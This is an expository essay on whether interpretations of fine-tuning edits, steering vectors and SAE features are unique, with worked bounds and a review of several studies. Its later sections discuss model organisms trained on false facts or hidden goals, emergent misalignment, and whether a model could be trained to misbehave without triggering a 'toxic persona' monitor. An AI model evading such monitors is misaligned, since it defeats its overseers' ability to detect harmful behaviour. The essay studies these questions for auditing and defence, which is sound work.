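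Features that change from run to run can also lie in a stable subspace. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features still tended to lie in the same subspace across runs. In a simulation where 20 true factors shared one plane, the SAEs recovered the plane much more reliably than the individual factors. For such features, a claim that an edit acts within the subspace could hold under a new seed even when a claim about one feature would not.

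### Base-model dictionaries and what an adapter adds

An SAE trained on the base model may also have no suitable feature for something that fine-tuning introduced. Prasanth K (2026) tested this in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* by training LoRA adapters of four ranks on Gemma-2-9B, subtracting the base model's activations from the modified model's, and passing the differences through Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the base model. At every rank and layer tested, the reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference itself, so reconstructing every difference as zero would have been more accurate. For new SAEs trained on the differences, the error on new text was only 0.34 to 0.65 times as large as the difference.

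The new SAEs show that the differences have some learnable structure. The failure of the old ones is harder to interpret. An SAE adds a fixed offset to each reconstruction, which suits whole activations. Subtracting one activation from another cancels any such offset, but the SAE still adds it when reconstructing the difference. A dictionary could therefore contain every direction the adapter uses and still fail this test. A fairer test would reconstruct the base and modified activations separately and subtract the results.

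Prasanth K also compared each direction in the new dictionaries with its closest match in Gemma Scope. The new directions align with the old ones about as well as random directions do. The average cosine was about 0.071, and the medians were 0.066 to 0.067. With random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the largest of 16,384 cosines would typically be about 0.066. Prasanth K describes the average as slightly above a random value of zero, but that baseline doesn't account for picking the closest of 16,384 directions. One possible reason for the weak alignment is that many of the new directions hardly moved from their random starting values, since each SAE trained on only about a million token vectors.

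Prasanth K used one seed and did not compare two SAEs trained on the base model, so the study can't separate the adapter's effect from ordinary variation between SAEs. The adapters also didn't change the model's answers to test prompts, so the study can't show whether the new features affect behaviour. Base-model dictionaries plausibly miss part of an edit, but this experiment doesn't show how much. OpenAI's "toxic persona" direction is a dictionary feature that did capture part of an edit.

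### Preferring the smallest or simplest edit

Preferring small or simple edits can make an answer unique without any claim about hidden concepts. For steering vectors, one could choose the shortest vector with a given first-order effect, which removes any component in the null space. But the answer depends on how one measures length. If someone records formality in numbers ten times as large, the smallest weights that fit the two-copies data are about 0.01 for medical content and 0.099 for formality, so formality accounts for 99% of each prediction, compared with half on the original scale.

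The choice of scale is not always arbitrary, because training can depend on it too. Ordinary gradient descent from zero would reach exactly those weights on the new scale and (0.5, 0.5) on the old one. In that setting, training does return the smallest weights that fit. From other starting points it may not, as in the run that ended at (0.9, 0.1).

Sparsity rules can improve agreement between runs without being true of the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared top-k SAEs with SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations, at about the same number of active features. The penalty cut the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of activation variance explained from 89% to 83%. The runs may agree more because the penalty helps the SAEs recover the model's real features, or because it restricts every run to the same approximation.

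Gerasimov and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, where there were no learned features to find. Few features were stable across seeds, although automatic labels could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something about the trained network that plausible labels alone do not. Anyone who uses a penalty to make features agree could also test it on a random network, where high agreement would suggest that the penalty was producing it.

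A researcher can check how well a smallest-update rule describes LoRA training. The smallest update that gives the adapted matrix the same outputs on the inputs that occur is ΔWP, which is ΔW with its undetermined part removed. LoRA training can leave that part in place, so the researcher could measure its share of ΔW's squared length in each of ten runs. If the share is large, the rule may still give a convenient standard form for the edit, but it does not describe the edits that training produces.

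## Which claims hold for every equivalent edit

A researcher can look for claims that are true of every edit that fits a given kind of evidence, instead of choosing one edit by a rule. Such claims are *invariant* for that kind of evidence. In the two-copies model, "the weights add up to 1" is invariant for the training data, but "the model relies on medical content" is not.

Adding one informal medical question to the data makes "the model ignores formality" invariant too. More evidence can add invariant claims but can't remove any, because it only rules edits out. Requiring less of an edit can remove invariant claims, because it lets more edits qualify. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that dropping some of the questions an explanation has to answer can't make it unique, since this only lets more explanations answer the rest.

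One counterexample shows that a claim doesn't hold for every equivalent edit, but showing that it does hold requires a proof that covers them all. Without such a proof, a researcher can only search hard for exceptions.

### Verdicts on the five kinds of claim

Suppose first that the only evidence is the modified model's outputs, and that any other edit to the base model that produces the same outputs counts as equivalent.

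Claims about an adapter's individual coordinates don't hold for every equivalent edit. For ordinary adapters of rank above 1, they fail even if the researcher knows the whole update matrix ΔW, because the same matrix can be factored in many ways. At rank 1, a claim such as "this component is most active on *Wait*" does hold once ΔW is known. At higher ranks, the researcher can restate the claim in terms of the row or column space of ΔW, or train an adapter such as TopKLoRA, whose units don't mix freely, and look for the same units in other runs.

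The claim that a direction represents something also doesn't hold for every equivalent edit, because quite different vectors can have the same effect. Researchers still infer what a direction represents from steering results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model fine-tuned on risky financial data. Fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised the MASK score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another. The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction.

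Even if fine-tuning had rotated the honesty direction by 60 degrees, the old vector would still have half its length along the new direction, so it could still make the model more honest. The steered scores were far above the original 56.3%, so the vector could have lost much of its effect without anyone noticing. A direct test would extract the honesty vector again from the fine-tuned model and take its cosine with the old one. Repeated extractions from a single model would show how much the cosine varies without fine-tuning.

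Even an unrotated vector might not represent honesty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and copying the activations into the model's run on an input without the property must make the model more likely to treat that input as having it. If the vector's direction met all three conditions, we could call it *a* representation of honesty, but other directions might meet them too.

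Outputs can't show where an edit acts either. Steering vectors added at layer 3 and at layer 10 each made Gemma 3 12B acknowledge hints more often. Experiments on a model's internals help, but they test a particular edit, and a retrained model might depend on different attention heads from the ones Haseeb and Tahir replaced. Getting the same result from the replacement across several training runs would strengthen the claim. Cheng and colleagues' circuits for refusal have similar support, because three different vectors worked through much the same connections.

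A claim that a cause exists can hold for every equivalent edit even when the claim that it is the only cause does not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists inferring uniqueness from existence among the common gaps between claims and evidence in interpretability. Nadaf's experiments support the claim that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct contains a subspace whose removal throughout a particular fine-tune prevents misalignment. Calling that subspace *the* cause would also require a thorough search that finds no other.

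Claims about what the model learned from training are the hardest to establish. Even knowing the base model and every number in the edit is not enough, because different data can produce the same edit. Supporting these claims takes new training runs, some with different seeds, some with one feature of the data changed, and some with another base model. A narrower claim, such as "all ten runs of this recipe made this model broadly misaligned", is easier to support.

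### Bounds on a steering vector

A claim that fails the test may still be true within limits. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and later layers read only the first two. The outputs show that a steering vector has the values 3 and 0 there, so v = (3, 0, z) for some unknown z. Let the concept direction be c = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of v along c is

c·v = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8z = 1.8 + 0.8z

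Without a further assumption, c·v could be any number. If the length of v is at most 5, then 9 + z² ≤ 25, so z lies between −4 and 4, and c·v lies between −1.4 and 5.0, which means it could still be positive or negative. For example, the vectors (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, −4) produce the same outputs, but their cosines with the concept direction are 1 and −0.28.

If the length is at most 3.2, z lies between about −1.11 and 1.11, and c·v lies between about 0.91 and 2.69. Under this limit, every vector that fits must point at least partly towards the concept.

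For the general formula, let v₁ be the part of v that later layers read. Split c into c₁, the part in the space they read, and c₀, the part at right angles to that space. If ‖v‖ ≤ R, then c·v lies between

c₁·v₁ − ‖c₀‖√(R² − ‖v₁‖²) and c₁·v₁ + ‖c₀‖√(R² − ‖v₁‖²)

The square root is the greatest possible length of the hidden part of v, which matters most when it lies along c₀. When c₀ isn't zero, the sign is fixed if

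R² < ‖v₁‖² + (c₁·v₁)²/‖c₀‖²

In the example, this means R must be below 3.75. If c₀ is zero, the outputs determine c·v exactly, with no limit on length.

A conclusion about the sign therefore depends on having a good reason for the limit. Researchers often limit steering strength by checking that the text stays coherent. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of GPT-4o's answers incoherent. But coherence can't limit z in the example, because the model writes the same text whether z is 4 or 4,000. A coherence check gives some support for a limit in a real model, because a large enough step in a direction that later layers normally ignore may move the activations to a region where those layers respond to it.

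If the vector is a difference of means, it has a firmer limit, because it can't be longer than the largest difference within a pair. Measuring the pairs therefore gives a value for R. This limit doesn't cover vectors made by other methods, such as Jacob G-W's much longer replacement vectors for writing code.

### Whether an interpretation has to be unique

Some researchers want more than bounds because they want to understand the model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but that the lack of one is a problem for understanding. Someone given two explanations for a model's score of 4, one based on medical content and the other on formality, doesn't yet know why the model gave that score.

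Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations at each layer. They think a network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. A footnote refers to an argument that the ur-explanation is unique, but the cross-reference is broken in the published version.

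Explanatory faithfulness is a sensible standard for a single edit, since researchers can record its activations. But they first have to decide which activations an explanation must match. An explanation in terms of a LoRA adapter's inner units could match that adapter but not the same edit factored into different matrices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, including how much precision they need.

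On the pragmatic view, an interpretation only has to predict and control the model, even if others would do so equally well. A steering vector that reliably prevents dangerous answers is worth having even if 800 other vectors would work too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes one version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who advise researchers to choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal. The paper replies that success on a test task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. This requirement is weaker than uniqueness, because it allows for other explanations that would also achieve the goal.

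Others hold that only what the equivalent descriptions share is real, and that the rest is notation. Classical mechanics provides the usual example. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian method starts from ½mẋ² − ½kx², where x is position and ẋ is velocity. The Hamiltonian method starts from p²/2m + ½kx², where p = mẋ is momentum. Both lead to the same equation of motion, mẍ = −kx, so it would be odd to ask which is the true description of the spring. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) gives the general theorem for particles moving in a potential.

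The comparison suits equivalent LoRA factors, because the matrix M converts one pair into the other much as p = mẋ converts velocity into momentum, but it doesn't suit the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which behave differently on informal medical questions. Even in mechanics, the conversion works only if each momentum corresponds to exactly one velocity, a condition that *Two types of variational integrators and their equivalence* (2018) states explicitly.

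What equivalent descriptions share also depends on the evidence. A free particle moves at constant velocity whether its Lagrangian is ½ẋ² or e^ẋ, but the two Lagrangians give it different momenta. *Not so Classical Mechanics* notes that some systems have infinitely many inequivalent Lagrangians for the same paths, and that classically equivalent Hamiltonians can lead to different quantum theories. Quantum experiments may therefore distinguish descriptions that no classical experiment could. Not everyone agrees, however, that matching predictions make two theories the same. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) cites Heinrich Hertz, who compared two accounts of mechanics that seemed to agree in every observable consequence but suggested different conceptions of the physical world.

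Several accounts can also be true at different levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, so a biologist can treat the opening of an ion channel as a single step in one explanation and as a process with parts in another. Similarly, "the adapter adds a multiple of b at layer 24" and "the model now plays a reckless character" could both be true of one edit. But differences in level don't reconcile the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they held the explanatory goal and the kind of simplification fixed.

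### A test for shared interpretations

If two edits have different weights, they might still work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to describe how either model works. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. For a given pair of models, the test has three steps:

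1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour.
2. Measure how well a linear map converts one model's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model.

If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

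Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01, so the test detected degrees of similarity among models that were all at least 96% accurate.

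Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences about two people, for which earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

Making the variants requires knowing which components don't matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits. If a model has several valid circuits, choosing a different one could produce different variants and perhaps a different score. Despite this limitation, the test would suit ten retrained adapters whose weights differ.

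### Whether invariant claims explain anything

A critic could object that invariant claims don't explain anything. If the class contains every edit with the same outputs, the invariant claims about an edit are only those that follow from the outputs and from what we already know about the base model. For example, "Adding this vector makes the text more formal" restates the result of the experiment. On this view, the only claims that pass the test are ones we could have made without interpreting the edit.

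Sun and Toneva define interpretive compression as the greatest distance between any two models that implement the same interpretation. If the interpretation is the entire network, only one model implements it, so the compression is zero. If the interpretation is just "something produces these outputs", every model with those outputs implements it, and the compression is as large as possible. An interpretation that holds for more models tends to give less information about each of them.

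The objection is largely right when the only evidence is outputs. Even then, some consequences are surprising. For example, the theorem of Roeder and colleagues implies that many edits produce identical final activations. Evidence from inside the model can support more informative claims, such as that several edits shift the activations in nearly the same direction. Relaxing the test would also allow more informative claims, but some would be false of edits that fit the evidence equally well.

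### Reading the purpose of a fine-tune from its traces

Auditing is a good test of the pragmatic view, because an auditor may only need to find out what a fine-tune was for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. Some had been trained on false facts about subjects such as baking, some to give bad advice, and some to play a game with a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

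They ran each modified model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tune and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret these averages, they inserted them into a prompt that makes a model name related words, and separately added them to the modified model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the answers turned into baking instructions.

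An AI agent used this material to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. With only five further questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation data identified 39%. The first agent also described 30% of the organisms in detail, compared with 1% for the second.

This is a clear success for the pragmatic view, because it didn't require showing that the average difference was the only direction that would reveal the purpose, or that it represented baking. Minder and colleagues did check that the direction affects the model's output. When they replaced each activation's component along it with the base model's value, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose. As a control, they used the difference between two activations from ordinary chat text rather than a random vector, which might have little effect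 only because it lies close to the null space.

But edits that teach the same thing don't always leave the same traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed the documents about false facts with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent could reliably identify more than the general topic. Two of the three models tested still learned most of the false facts, while the third, Llama 3.2 1B, learned them less well. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. An auditor can learn something about the training from a trace, but can't conclude that a model is safe because no trace was found.

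### What a correct prediction establishes

Wang and colleagues used their "toxic persona" direction to predict misalignment. Its activity rose more in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined than in any of the aligned versions.

Perfect separation of misaligned from aligned models is weaker evidence when the direction was chosen from 2.1 million, because some directions could separate the models by chance. With, say, nine misaligned and nine aligned models, a direction that ranked them at random would put all the misaligned ones on top with probability 1 in 48,620, so about 43 of 2.1 million independent directions would do so. Wang and colleagues also required their direction to steer misalignment, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for their result. A paper that reported only the separation would need to test the direction on models that weren't used to choose it.

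They also found that the direction's activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment tests still gave 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. They propose using the direction as an early warning. However, each mixture produced a separate model, and the models trained on 5% bad data did not later become misaligned, so "early" refers to a lower proportion of bad data, not to time. Those models may have had a fault the tests missed, or the direction may respond to bad data even when the data do no harm.

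All these models came from the same base, so the differences in the toxic persona direction's activity must come from fine-tuning. But the prediction doesn't establish that this direction alone is responsible for misalignment, because nine others also increased misalignment when Wang and colleagues added them and reduced it when they subtracted them. The effects varied by direction. For example, the toxic persona direction led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while a direction associated with sarcasm did cause factual errors. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The claim that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthens some group of persona features therefore has broader support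 than any claim about one direction.

Other predictions give no information about the edit. Zhang and colleagues could predict from the original model's activations on a question how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. A method that never uses the edit can't show what the edit changed, however accurate it is. Anyone who predicts behaviour from a modified model's activations should therefore also report how well the original model's activations predict it.

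A version of the uniqueness question still applies to the pragmatic view. A monitor works if the feature it tracks accompanies the behaviour in every edit it will encounter, including edits made with other recipes or by someone trying to hide the behaviour. The auditor could test this by trying to train a model that misbehaves while the toxic persona direction stays inactive. If that succeeds, the direction is still useful for monitoring ordinary fine-tunes, but not as a general safeguard.

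### What a paper should report

A paper that interprets an edit should state what evidence it allows, which alternative edits the researchers tried, and how much the answer varied. For the three-coordinate example, it could report that the outputs fix the first two coordinates and that, for vectors no longer than 3.2, the component along the concept direction lies between 0.91 and 2.69. The paper should also explain where the limit of 3.2 came from. If it reports only the researcher's own vector, readers can't tell whether another equally good vector would give a component with the same sign.

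*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation report the whole class instead of one member. It also recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomised weights, where there should be nothing to find. This requires no retraining, so it takes little compute even for large models.

Some of the variation comes from the analysis rather than the edit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence is not robust to them. An equivalent check for a persona direction is to report the result for every reasonable way of measuring it, since the sign of the shift that Drake and Eberstadt measured depended on which one they used.

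For a full adapter there is rarely a formula for the bounds, so the range has to be estimated from the rival edits that have been trained. This range is too narrow if those edits miss the extremes, which can easily happen when only the seed varies. Searching for the extremes directly is more informative. One edit is trained to fit the evidence while making the claimed quantity as large as possible, and another to fit it while making the quantity as small as possible. If both fit and the quantity has opposite signs, the claim about its sign fails. If the search finds no change of sign, the paper should still report how long the search ran and how closely each rival had to match the original edit.
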